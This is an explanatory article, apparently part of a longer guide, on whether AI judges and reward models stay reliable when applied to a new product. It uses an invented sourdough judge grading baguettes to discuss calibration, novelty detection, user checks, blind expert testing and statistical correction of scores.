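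Agreement among several AI judges may be weak evidence that their judgments are right. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared twelve language models with experts who rated replies to hateful posts. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In one type of comparison, the model OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.390 with the other models and 0.107 with the experts. It agreed more with another model than with the experts in 109 of 132 comparisons. The models probably share an idea of what makes a good reply, one that differs from the experts' idea. The models tested are older and freely available, so the result may not hold for the strongest current ones.

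*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports more favourable results. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote appraisals of research papers on microbes and cancer. Their long answers were as similar to an individual expert's as the experts' answers were to one another's. The models again agreed most with each other, partly because they wrote at length while the experts were brief, so two models had more chances to make the same point.

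AI judges can also match experts when the question is narrow. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses them for three tasks, including deciding whether a formula matches a published one. Five experts relabelled a sample of the decisions without seeing the AI judge's labels. On all three tasks, agreement between the judge and the experts was within the range of agreement among the experts.

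Experts need little personal judgment to decide whether two formulas match, because all the relevant features are on the page. Rating a medical answer requires more judgment, because its value depends on how a specialist balances accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Counting the cuts on a baguette is more like the first task, and choosing the best baguette in Paris is more like the second.

### In warehouses and kitchens

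Retailers already use general models to grade food. In May 2026 the American supermarket chain Albertsons announced a tool, based on Google's Gemini models, for inspecting fresh produce in its distribution centres. An inspector submits a photograph, the tool rates the produce against the company's quality standards, and the inspector decides whether to approve the rating. According to Google Cloud's *Albertsons Companies brings consumers fresh produce, fast*, the tool scores strawberries on seven dimensions.

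This design supplies the standard from outside, in line with the case for general models, but Albertsons is extending it gradually. The tool started with strawberries and red and green grapes in selected centres. Other berries come next, followed by more fresh products. The company doesn't explain this order or say how much work each new product requires. The gradual expansion would make sense if every product needs its own specification and checks, even with the same underlying model.

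Albertsons calls the ratings "highly accurate" and says they vary less between inspectors and shifts than before, but it released no specific figures, according to PYMNTS's *Albertsons Builds AI That Grades Produce Before It Ships* (2026). Consistent ratings can still be inaccurate, since a tool that gave every punnet of strawberries a 7 would be perfectly consistent. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small AI judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

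Other users keep people more closely involved. *TacSushi* (2026), a study of robots that make sushi, had five people and three vision-language models rate the appearance of each result on the same five-point scale. The human average made up 62.5% of the final score. The raters worked from photographs, so they could not judge taste.

Home bakers can already buy something close to the sourdough judge. *Loaflo*, a sourdough app from No Worries! Lifestyle, is advertised as giving instant feedback on crust, crumb and overall bake quality from a photograph of a loaf. Its App Store page cites no comparison with bakers' verdicts, for sourdough or any other bread. The app's average rating of 4.6 out of 5 from 386 users suggests that they like it, but doesn't show that it assesses their bread correctly.

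## Will the system or its user notice that the judgment has become unreliable?

A bakery that has just started using its sourdough judge on baguettes has scores but no expert verdicts to compare them with. It can still look for warning signs in the baguettes, in the judge's output and in how the judge reacts to simple tests. But most automatic warnings respond to unfamiliar items, and the judge can be right about an unfamiliar item or wrong about a familiar-looking one. The table sorts 100 invented baguettes by whether they look familiar and whether the judge's verdict is correct.

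| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the training sourdoughs | 50 | 20 |
| Looks unlike them | 15 | 15 |

A *novelty detector* is a program that flags items unlike those in the training data. Even a perfect one would flag only the 30 baguettes in the bottom row. The judge was right about half of those, and the detector would miss 20 of the 35 wrong verdicts. If the bakery had a person check the flagged baguettes and accepted the judge's verdicts on the rest, 29% of those accepted verdicts would still be wrong, compared with 35% without the detector.

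The 20 missed errors are typical of concept shift. A sour baguette can have the same pH and pore size as a good pain au levain, so its measurements would not trigger an alarm. In the extreme case of the two invented experts, a detector would flag nothing, even though the judge puts 41% of baguette pairs in the wrong order.

### The judge's own confidence

The easiest warning sign to check is the confidence that the judge already reports. For a pair of items, this confidence comes from the gap between their scores, which is why the sourdough judge is 87% confident that the sour baguette B beats the crisp baguette A.

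LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured how this confidence changes when texts become unfamiliar. They had one reward model choose the better of two English summaries. Then they translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

They measured calibration by the expected calibration error. This sorts the model's choices into ten bands by stated confidence, takes the size of the difference in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct choices, and averages these differences, weighting each band by the number of choices in it. Suppose a judge is 80% confident about 60 pairs and gets 70% of them right, and is 60% confident about another 40 and gets 65% right. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

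| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Unfamiliar summaries reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar source texts did, and they also made calibration worse. If the model was overconfident in every band, adding its calibration error to its accuracy in the table gives a rough estimate of its average confidence. On that assumption, confidence fell less when accuracy fell more. Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only about 1, while translating the source texts lowered accuracy by 2 points and confidence by almost 6.

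In a separate experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random to make the text gradually less familiar. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence and the model became overconfident. When they changed many, confidence dropped too, and calibration ended up better than on normal text. But a judge can be perfectly calibrated and still useless if it is 50% confident about everything and right half the time. With so many words changed, it is also unclear whether the summary that people originally preferred was still the better one.

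These results come from a single reward model, now three years old, and LeVine and colleagues don't claim that random word changes resemble any real shift. But the middle of the range matters to a bakery, because a baguette is only slightly unfamiliar, unlike a picture of random dots.

Good calibration on familiar items is weak evidence about new ones, as a newer reward model shows. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge from camera images how well a simulated robot is doing at tasks such as opening a door. They calibrated its confidence by dividing each score gap by a fitted number, τ, before applying the Bradley–Terry formula.

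The model's calibration error was only 4.3 points on the tasks it had trained on, and a more flexible correction reduced it to 0.1. Krack and colleagues then tried the model on closing a drawer, though it had trained only on opening one. Its ranking accuracy fell from 93% to 51%. They attribute this to the reference scores for the new task, which were mostly all-or-nothing, while the model's scores rose gradually. The ranking held up better on recordings of a competent robot, with Kendall's tau falling from 0.94 to 0.72. They report no calibration for the new task, but a model that ranks at chance can't be right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, unless its confidence is very rarely that high.

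Calibrating the judge by dividing by τ can lower its confidence in a wrong choice but can't reverse the choice. If the bakery fits τ on sourdough and gets 2, the judge's confidence in baguette B drops from 87% to 72%, and no positive value of τ can bring it below 50%.

Large general-purpose models can also give a confidence figure when the prompt asks for one. That figure is generated text like the rest of the answer, and the user has no reason to believe it until someone has checked it against results. In the 2026 comparison of clinical AI tools described earlier, current general models reported larger differences between the systems than the specialists did, which suggests that such judges can overstate differences even in a familiar field.

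### Detecting novelty from the scores

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar texts from the reward model's scores alone, using a formula called the energy score:

$$S = -\ln\left(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}\right)$$

A higher energy score is meant to indicate a less familiar pair. Two loaves that the judge scores 6 and 5 get an energy score of −6.31, and two that it scores 2 and 1 get −2.31. The judge's confidence is 73% for both pairs because the gap is 1 in each, so the energy score adds information that the confidence doesn't provide.

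The method's result can reflect quality rather than familiarity. The method comes from classifiers, where a high score for "cat" indicates that a picture resembles the cats in the training data. A reward model's score is supposed to rise with quality instead, so two very bad sourdoughs look as unfamiliar as two strange loaves. The invented baguettes A and B, with scores of 5.1 and 7.0, get −7.14, which makes them look more familiar than the two decent sourdoughs with scores of 6 and 5.

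In the translation experiment, the energy score detected unfamiliar pairs only weakly. It scored an unfamiliar pair higher than a familiar one 73% of the time when the summaries were in another language, and 63% of the time when only the source text was. An alarm threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified about 71% of the other.

### Disagreement between judges

Another approach is to train several judges on the same sourdoughs, with different random starting values or different samples of the loaves, and see whether they agree about a baguette. Researchers call such a group an *ensemble*. If the judges' scores are far apart, the training data don't determine how to score the baguette.

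This works well when the problem is underspecification. The acidity judge and the aroma judge from the earlier example give the same baguette 1.2 and 4.8, which shows that neither score is very trustworthy.

But if both judges had started with weights of zero, each would have ended with 0.3 on each cue. Both would then give the baguette 3.0, and they would agree because they started from the same weights, not because of any evidence about baguettes. An ensemble therefore needs members that differ in ways that could change their scores.

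An ensemble also can't reveal an error that every member learned from the training labels. Judges trained on the sourdough expert's verdicts would all learn that acidity is good, so they would agree that the sour baguette is better. Using general-purpose models from different developers may not solve this. In the study of replies to hateful posts, AI judges agreed with one another much more than with experts.

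### Distance from the training loaves

A more direct novelty test uses the network's hidden representations (its internal lists of numbers) to measure the distance from a new item to the most similar training items. It then compares that distance with the usual distance between neighbouring training items.

Suppose the bakery's alarm uses three cues and goes off when a baguette's distance from the most similar sourdough reaches 2. Baguette A has 7 for crumb openness, 2 for acidity and 5 for crust darkness, and its nearest sourdough has 6, 5 and 5, so the distance is √(1² + 3² + 0²) ≈ 3.2. Baguette B has 7, 7 and 7, and its nearest sourdough has 6, 7 and 7, so the distance is 1. The alarm flags A but not B, although the judge's errors on the two are almost equal in size. It scores A 3.0 points too low and B 3.2 points too high.

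A network may also have dropped features that didn't help it grade sourdough. If two baguettes differ only in such a feature, the network represents them with the same list of numbers, and the test can't tell them apart. The test also requires access to the network and its training data. Developers don't always release the data, which is partly why LeVine and colleagues chose a method that uses only the scores.

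Looking at the nearest training items can help a person notice a problem even without an automatic alarm. *Contrastive Identification* (2021) compared several ways of helping people spot covariate shift in images. The most effective method showed new images beside their nearest neighbours, which it found using the representation of a model trained to estimate how much more common an image is in one dataset than in the other. If the judge's closest match for a baguette was a dense, dark country loaf, a baker who saw it would have good reason to doubt the score.

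### Estimating accuracy from ungraded baguettes

The signs so far concern single items, but a bakery may mainly want to know how many of the judge's verdicts on baguettes are right. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work this out without assumptions, but in the same paper they proposed a practical method called *average thresholded confidence*.

Suppose the judge gives the right verdict on 92 of 100 graded sourdoughs that were not in its training data. The bakery finds the confidence level that 92 of the 100 verdicts exceed, which might be 61%. It then counts how many of 100 verdicts on ungraded baguettes exceed 61%. If 74 do, it estimates that the judge is 74% accurate on baguettes.

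The method assumes that the link between errors and low confidence stays the same. If baguettes are harder to judge because their crumbs are unusual, and the judge's confidence falls, the estimate can be good. But if the judge is wrong about sour baguettes with high confidence, the estimate counts those errors as correct verdicts. In the translation experiment, estimated confidence fell so little for translated summaries that this method would probably have missed most of the lost accuracy.

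Agreement between two judges gives another estimate of their accuracy. If each gives the right pass/fail verdict 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of loaves. If they agree on only 68% of baguettes, then by the same formula each is right about 80% of the time. But judges trained on the same verdicts rarely make independent errors. They could agree on every baguette and still be wrong about a third of them, because both wrongly pass the same sour ones.

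A third family of methods assumes that only part of the relationship between items and verdicts has changed. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the share of good items and a few features to change together. For instance, baguettes could be better on average and also have more open crumbs. It assumes that among items with the same quality and the same values of those features, the other features are distributed as before. Under that assumption and some further conditions, the ungraded items are enough to work out how much has changed and therefore how accurate the model is. This is more flexible than assuming that only the features or only the share of good items has changed, but the ungraded baguettes can't confirm it either.

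### Checks that need no expert

Users of a finished app can run the checks below with a few baguettes and a camera, even though they can't train an ensemble or inspect a hidden representation.

| Check | What a failure suggests | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and score the same baguette several times | Small differences between scores mean nothing | The judge may make the same error every time |
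| Change the light or the distance | The score depends on the picture as well as the bread | The standard may be wrong |
| Change something irrelevant, such as the plate or the bakery's name | The judge uses a shortcut | It may use other shortcuts |
| Include a plainly burnt baguette | The judge misreads a dark crust or rewards it | It may not tell a good baguette from a fair one |
| Leave a crisp baguette in a plastic bag overnight | If the score stays the same, the judge can't detect crispness | It may give crispness the wrong weight |
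| Ask for reasons and compare them with the bread | The judge reports features that aren't there or don't show in a photograph | The stated reasons may not have produced the score |

The user can score the same product several times to see how much its score varies. If one baguette gets 6.8, 7.1 and 7.4 from three photographs, a difference of 0.3 between two baguettes is too small to show which is better. Each score needs a new photograph, because many programs return exactly the same score for the same file. If an AI judge compares two texts, the user can run a similar test by swapping their order and checking whether it still picks the same text.

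The sourdough judge would fail the burnt-baguette check. Its weight on crust darkness is positive, so charring baguette A from a darkness of 5 to 10 raises the baguette's score from 5.1 to 6.1. A developer could fix this and the judge would then pass, but, as calculated earlier, it would still score the sour, soft baguette higher than the mild, crisp one.

People seem to judge a model largely by whether it agrees with them in cases where they feel sure, at least when they have little information about its accuracy. Lu and Yin (2021) found this in three experiments, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. The check makes sense if models that get easy cases wrong also tend to get hard ones wrong. But almost any bread judge will reject a charred baguette, so its agreement with the user there is little evidence that it can judge the similar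 baguettes the user needs help with.

The reasons a judge gives for its scores are most useful when they show that it is applying the wrong standard. If it praises a baguette's "pleasant tang", it is probably applying a standard it learned for sourdough, and if it praises the crispness of a crust it has seen only in a photograph, it is guessing. A sensible reason is weaker evidence that the judgment is reliable, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for a score it reached in some other way.

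### Do people rely less on a model after a shift?

Two papers examine how much people rely on a model when the items it judges differ from those it was trained on. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studies covariate shift. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports an experiment on each of three tasks, with 1,296 participants per task.

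In one task, participants predicted from a defendant's record whether that person would break the terms of release before trial, and in another, whether the person would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options. Liu and colleagues trained simple models for all three tasks, leaving out defendants under 25 in one task and under 26 in the other, and biographies shorter than 281 characters. Each participant then judged ten cases like those in the training data and ten of the kind left out.

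| Task | People alone, familiar → unfamiliar | Model alone, familiar → unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Release terms | 60.9% → 55.9% | 68.4% → 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% → 54.5% | 65.5% → 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% → 68.4% | 84.1% → 76.6% |

In the two crime tasks, people agreed with the model about 10 points less often on young defendants than on older ones. Much of this drop may just mean that people and the model judge young defendants differently, rather than that people noticed the model was less reliable. Groups who never saw the model's predictions while deciding also matched them less often on young defendants. In the reoffending task, the drop was statistically significant in all three of those groups but in only one of the three groups who did see the predictions.

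Agreement with the model about professions did not fall, and it was usually slightly higher for the short, unfamiliar biographies. Liu and colleagues suggest that people had too little text to feel confident, so they relied on the model. This was not necessarily a mistake, since the model was still more accurate than people working alone. But it means that users who are unsure can rely more on a model just when it has become less accurate.

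Some participants could also experiment with the model by changing a defendant's age or deleting a word from a biography and seeing how the prediction changed. Their decisions were no more accurate than those of participants given fixed explanations, and they were no less likely to accept wrong predictions. In the crime tasks, however, they were more likely to call the assistance useful. A home baker who has tried all six checks may likewise trust the judge more than the results justify, unless the baker decides beforehand what would count as a failure.

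### What people expect after seeing a success

A user who has watched a judge grade sourdough well has to guess how it will do on baguettes. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied this kind of guess. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such responses, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

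For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For example, they treated a correct answer about a television comedy as irrelevant to arithmetic. A statistical model of the responses predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

Reasonable expectations about what a model could do often turned out to be wrong. Llama-2 70B, a language model from 2023, worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic sum wrong. It also tracked which footballer was playing where in one puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. A person who could do the first task in either pair could nearly always do the second.

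Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched the models' actual results. In the formula, $b$ is the probability a person gives to a correct answer, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't:

$$\ell = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

A larger α puts more weight on doubting answers that turn out to be wrong. Each value of α suits a user who relies on the model only when the expected chance of success is above α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The results are on a scale from 0 to 1.

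| Language model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best when mistakes mattered little, but worst when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the evidence for the reversal is thin. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions that the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given it about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The expectations also came from the statistical model rather than directly from people, and the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions.

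The more solid finding is that both percentages are high enough to show that people would have expected each model to succeed, more often than not, on the questions it got wrong. If the judge grades sourdough well, that is likely to raise the bakery's expectations for baguettes because the two breads seem closely related, whether or not the judge's rule carries over.

### Warnings, explanations and feedback

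If people don't notice a failing model unaided, a better display might help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the model's confidence helped participants follow the model more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) found that showing a prediction's uncertainty made people agree with the model more, however large the uncertainty was. Even a display that works as intended helps only if the confidence figures are accurate. If a bakery's model misjudged the sour baguette, printing "87% confident" beside it would make the wrong verdict more persuasive.

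Novelty warnings also affect how much people trust a system. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found that detectors distinguished familiar from unfamiliar datasets with high accuracy across images, sounds and movement data. In a user study, participants trusted medical predictions with a high score from such a detector and were less willing to act on those with a low one. If a sour baguette looked familiar and triggered no warning, users would presumably take the lack of a warning as a reason to trust its grade.

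Explanations have a poorer record of helping users notice mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) found that participants who saw a simple model's inner workings were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes than those who saw only its output, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI system's advice. Participants rightly followed or rightly overrode the advice in 61.8% of cases with a bare recommendation and 66.9% with the most detailed version. The improvement came from following correct advice more often, but participants became no better at telling correct advice from wrong. When they overrode the system, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one.

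Training people to look for faults can also make them trust a system less without helping them judge when to rely on it. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system that highlighted the words behind its verdict. Some participants first practised on eight reviews, correcting the highlights and saying whether the advice was right before learning the answer. They then relied on the system less, but were no better at judging when to rely on it. One likely reason is that the researchers had chosen the practice reviews so that the advice was wrong on half of them, which made a poor first impression. A bakery that tests its judge only on trick cases could make the same mistake, because such cases don't show how often the judge normally fails.

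Resisting bad advice and accepting good advice are separate skills, and people who have one may lack the other. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) tested how misleading AI advice affected non-experts on an art task and professionals on a dermatology task. Accuracy on the affected cases fell from 51.2% to 34.0% in art and from 51.0% to 43.9% in dermatology. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the professionals kept their answer 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the non-experts. But when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the professionals switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The tasks were too different to attribute this to expertise alone. When the researchers lowered the quality of the advice partway through, performance dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

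Whether people adjust to an adviser's accuracy probably depends on whether they learn the right answers. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the correct answer after every question and adjusted their reliance to the adviser's accuracy within a few rounds. The paper notes that such prompt feedback is unusual, since people mostly ask a language model about things they don't already know. By contrast, participants in a stock-forecasting experiment in *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2021) relied about equally on a good algorithm and a poor one.

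Hospitals have a more modest approach that doesn't depend on anyone spotting a wrong verdict. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* recommends regularly going through a checklist of changes that could make a model unreliable, such as new imaging equipment, and giving front-line staff a way to request a formal review. One of its examples is a hip-fracture detection model that had come to rely on particular X-ray scanners and technicians. A bakery's checklist could include a new camera, a new oven, a new flour supplier and, above all, a new kind of bread. The staff who pack the baguettes will know about most of these changes before they show up in the scores.

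## How can a user test and correct the judge on the new product?

Warning signs can give a bakery reason to doubt its sourdough judge, but it needs expert verdicts on baguettes to measure how often the judge is right about them. A few dozen verdicts are enough to reveal a serious failure. The bakery can also use these verdicts to help repair the judge, as long as it sets some aside to test the repair.

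### Setting up a blind test

Suppose the bakery can afford an expert tasting of 40 baguettes. The baguettes should range from the best it can bake or buy to ones that are underbaked, burnt or a day old. If all 40 were good, the test would show little about how well the judge ranks baguettes and nothing about whether it catches bad ones. They should also come from different bakers and different days, because baguettes from one batch tend to share faults.

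When a sourdough judge scores baguettes, the riskiest cases are those where the standards for the two breads differ. The test therefore needs both mild and sour baguettes, with crisp and soft crusts in each group. If every sour baguette also had a soft crust, the user couldn't tell from the results which feature the judge had got wrong.

The drawback of a wide range of quality is that it makes ranking easier. Ten good baguettes and ten bad ones form 190 pairs, and 100 of these pairs contain one of each. A judge that gets all 100 right and guesses on the other 90 has an expected ranking accuracy of (100 + 45)/190 ≈ 76%, although it can't tell one good baguette from another. Calculating accuracy separately for pairs that the experts found close would help reveal this weakness.

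Each baguette carries only a code, so the experts don't know who baked it or how the judge scored it. They taste the baguettes in groups of about eight, each expert in a different random order. They rank the baguettes within each group, score each one from 0 to 10 and decide whether it could go on sale. Somebody photographs each baguette for the judge within the same hour, before the crust softens. A few baguettes appear twice under different codes, which shows how consistent each expert is. The bakery should write down beforehand what result it would accept, so that it isn't tempted to lower its standard afterwards.

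### Comparing rankings, scores and pass marks

These are invented results for one group of eight baguettes:

| Baguette | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Judge's score | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The judge puts 27 of the 28 pairs in the experts' order, an accuracy of 96%. Its only mistake is to place baguette 4 above baguette 5. Its scores are much less accurate. They are too high for seven of the eight baguettes, by as much as 3.5 points, and R² is only 1 − 36/42 ≈ 0.14. With a pass mark of 7, the experts pass three baguettes and the judge passes five, so two baguettes that the experts rejected would go on sale.

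Doubling the judge's score and subtracting 9 fixes most of this. A score of 5.5 becomes 2, 8 becomes 7, and 9 stays at 9. R² rises to 1 − 2/42 ≈ 0.95, and the judge now passes the same three baguettes as the experts. It still ranks baguettes 4 and 5 in the wrong order, because rescaling doesn't change a ranking. The bakery chose this rule to fit these eight baguettes, so it needs to test the rule on others to find out how well it works.

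### How much do 20 pairs prove?

If the judge agrees with the experts on 18 of 20 pairs, its accuracy in the test is 90%, but its accuracy over thousands of pairs could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ pairs, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

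where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 of 20, this works out at (0.996 ± 0.163)/1.192, or about 70% to 97%.

| Pairs in the experts' order | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85–93% |

All three results are 90%, but only the last would satisfy a bakery that required the whole interval to be at least 80%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many pairs. Twenty pairs are more useful for identifying a bad judge than for confirming a good one. A judge that gets only 10 of 20 right is very unlikely to be 90% accurate, but one that guesses still gets 13 or more right about 13% of the time.

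The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a loaf aren't. Suppose the judge ranks 19 of 20 baguettes perfectly but puts the best one last. That single mistake makes 19 of the 190 pairs wrong, so the accuracy is again 90%. The formula would treat the 190 pairs as separate evidence and give a range of about 85% to 94%, which is too narrow.

It is usually better to keep all 190 pairs and resample the baguettes than to use each baguette in only one pair, which would leave just ten pairs. A program draws 20 baguettes at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and calculates the judge's accuracy on pairs of different baguettes. It does this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the plausible range. If the true accuracy is 90% and the bell-shaped assumption used earlier holds, the 190 pairs are about as informative as 88 pairs that share no baguettes.

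A small test can also make a judge's pass/fail decisions look more reliable than they are. If the judge makes no errors on 30 baguettes, its error rate could still be near 10%, because a judge with that error rate has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of judging all 30 correctly. As a rule of thumb, no errors in $n$ items means an error rate below about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 baguettes judged without an error.

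Even this is optimistic if the bakery cares mainly about bad baguettes that pass. If one baguette in ten is bad, 30 random baguettes will include only about three bad ones. A judge that catches all three could still pass as many as 63% of bad baguettes. That's another reason to add bad baguettes to the test on purpose.

### When the experts disagree

The test treats the experts' verdicts as correct, but experts make mistakes too. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition*, Robert Hodgson (2008) measured how consistently judges at the California State Fair scored the same wine. He tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted a series of 30 wines that secretly included three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their three scores for that wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes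 gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Only about half of the panels gave awards that depended solely on the quality of the wine.

The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked. If bread experts are similar, the bakery can rely on them more to identify baguettes unfit for sale than to choose the best. Bread experts may be more consistent than wine judges, which the bakery can check with the hidden duplicates.

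Experts' mistakes limit how well even a perfect judge can score. Suppose each expert picks the better of two baguettes 85% of the time and all mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 75% of pairs. A perfect judge agrees with one expert on 85% of pairs, and a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with that expert on 78%. Comparing the judges with the majority verdict of three experts instead raises their agreement to 94% and 85%.

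A similar limit applies to scores. If two experts' scores for the same baguettes have a correlation of $r$, and their disagreement is only random error, no judge can be expected to have a correlation above $\sqrt{r}$ with one expert's scores. For $r = 0.6$, the limit is about 0.77. Averaging three experts' scores raises the limit to about 0.90. The bakery should therefore report both how well the experts agree with one another and how well the judge agrees with them. An accuracy of 78% would be disappointing if the experts agreed on 95% of pairs, but good if they agreed on 75%.

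If two experts each score the hidden duplicates consistently but one always prefers a darker crust, their disagreement reflects different standards rather than error. Averaging their scores would produce a standard that neither of them holds, so someone has to decide whose standard to use. Sivam Krish, whose company GoMicro AI sells grading systems for fresh produce, uses the buyer's. According to FreshPlaza's *AI removing the "subjectivity tax" on the supply chain*, his systems learn from sample images of what a particular buyer considers good and bad, and copy "the judgment of one human being". Growers can then check their fruit by the buyer's standard before shipping it. However, if the buyer's verdicts are inconsistent, the training labels will be too.

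### Correcting an average with a few expert scores

Sometimes the bakery doesn't need to trust the judge on each baguette, only to know how good its baguettes are on average. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, combines many scores from a model with a few from an expert. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr),$$

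where $f(x)$ is the judge's score and $y$ the expert's. The first part is the judge's average over $N$ baguettes that no expert has scored. The second part is the judge's average error on $n$ baguettes that the expert has scored.

Suppose the judge gives 1,000 of one week's baguettes an average of 7.1. The expert scores another 25, drawn at random from the same week, and gives them an average of 5.9. The judge gives those 25 an average of 7.4, which is 1.5 points too high. The corrected estimate for the week is 7.1 − 1.5 = 5.6. It is lower than the expert's 5.9 because, according to the judge's scores, the 25 baguettes happened to be slightly better than the rest.

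The gain is in precision. Suppose the expert's scores and the judge's both have a standard deviation of 1.5, while the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.6. With the expert's 25 scores alone, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 1.5/√25 ≈ 0.59. With the judge's scores added, it is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{1000}+\frac{0.6^2}{25}} \approx 0.25.$$

The expert would have to score about 135 baguettes to achieve this without the judge.

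The method doesn't require the judge to have learned the right rule, because the expert's scores correct its average error whatever the cause. But a poor judge can widen the margin. If its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the expert's, as the invented sourdough judge's do, the margin would be 0.72, which is wider than it would be without the judge. A later version, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), gives a poor judge less weight, which would reduce the margin here to about 0.57.

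The same calculation works for pass rates. If the judge passes 80% of the week's baguettes, and on 100 random ones it wrongly passes 12 and wrongly fails 2, the corrected pass rate is 70%.

The expert's baguettes have to be a random sample of the week's production. The 40 baguettes from the ranking test can't be used, because the bakery deliberately included unusual ones. The correction also applies only to the average, so it doesn't show which of the 1,000 baguettes are good.

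### Choosing a repair

Rescaling is the repair that takes the least work, and it is enough if the judge ranks baguettes well but scores them too high or too low. A rule like "double the score and subtract 9" requires estimating only two numbers, so a few dozen graded baguettes should be plenty. The bakery should check that the same rule suits different kinds of baguette, because each food in the food-mass study needed its own correction.

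If the ranking is wrong and the judge is a weighted sum of a few cues, the bakery can fit new weights to its baguette labels. In a neural network, developers often retrain only the last layers, as the peach researchers did. The final layer alone can have 2,000 weights, enough to match any grades the experts give to 40 baguettes. A perfect fit to those 40 therefore wouldn't show that the judge can grade others, so the bakery has to test the retrained judge on different baguettes. With a general-purpose model, the bakery can rewrite the standard in the prompt or add examples, but it still has to test the judge on baguettes it didn't use to make those changes.

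New weights can't make up for a missing cue. The invented sourdough judge, for example, doesn't measure crispness. Even with the baguette expert's exact weights for openness, acidity and darkness, its ranking accuracy would be only 72%, and more labels wouldn't raise it. If the retrained judge's accuracy stops improving as the bakery adds labels, but is still well below what the experts' own consistency allows, a missing cue is a likely cause. The bakery then has to add a measurement, such as a recording of the crust as it breaks, and build a new judge that uses it.

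### What the old labels add

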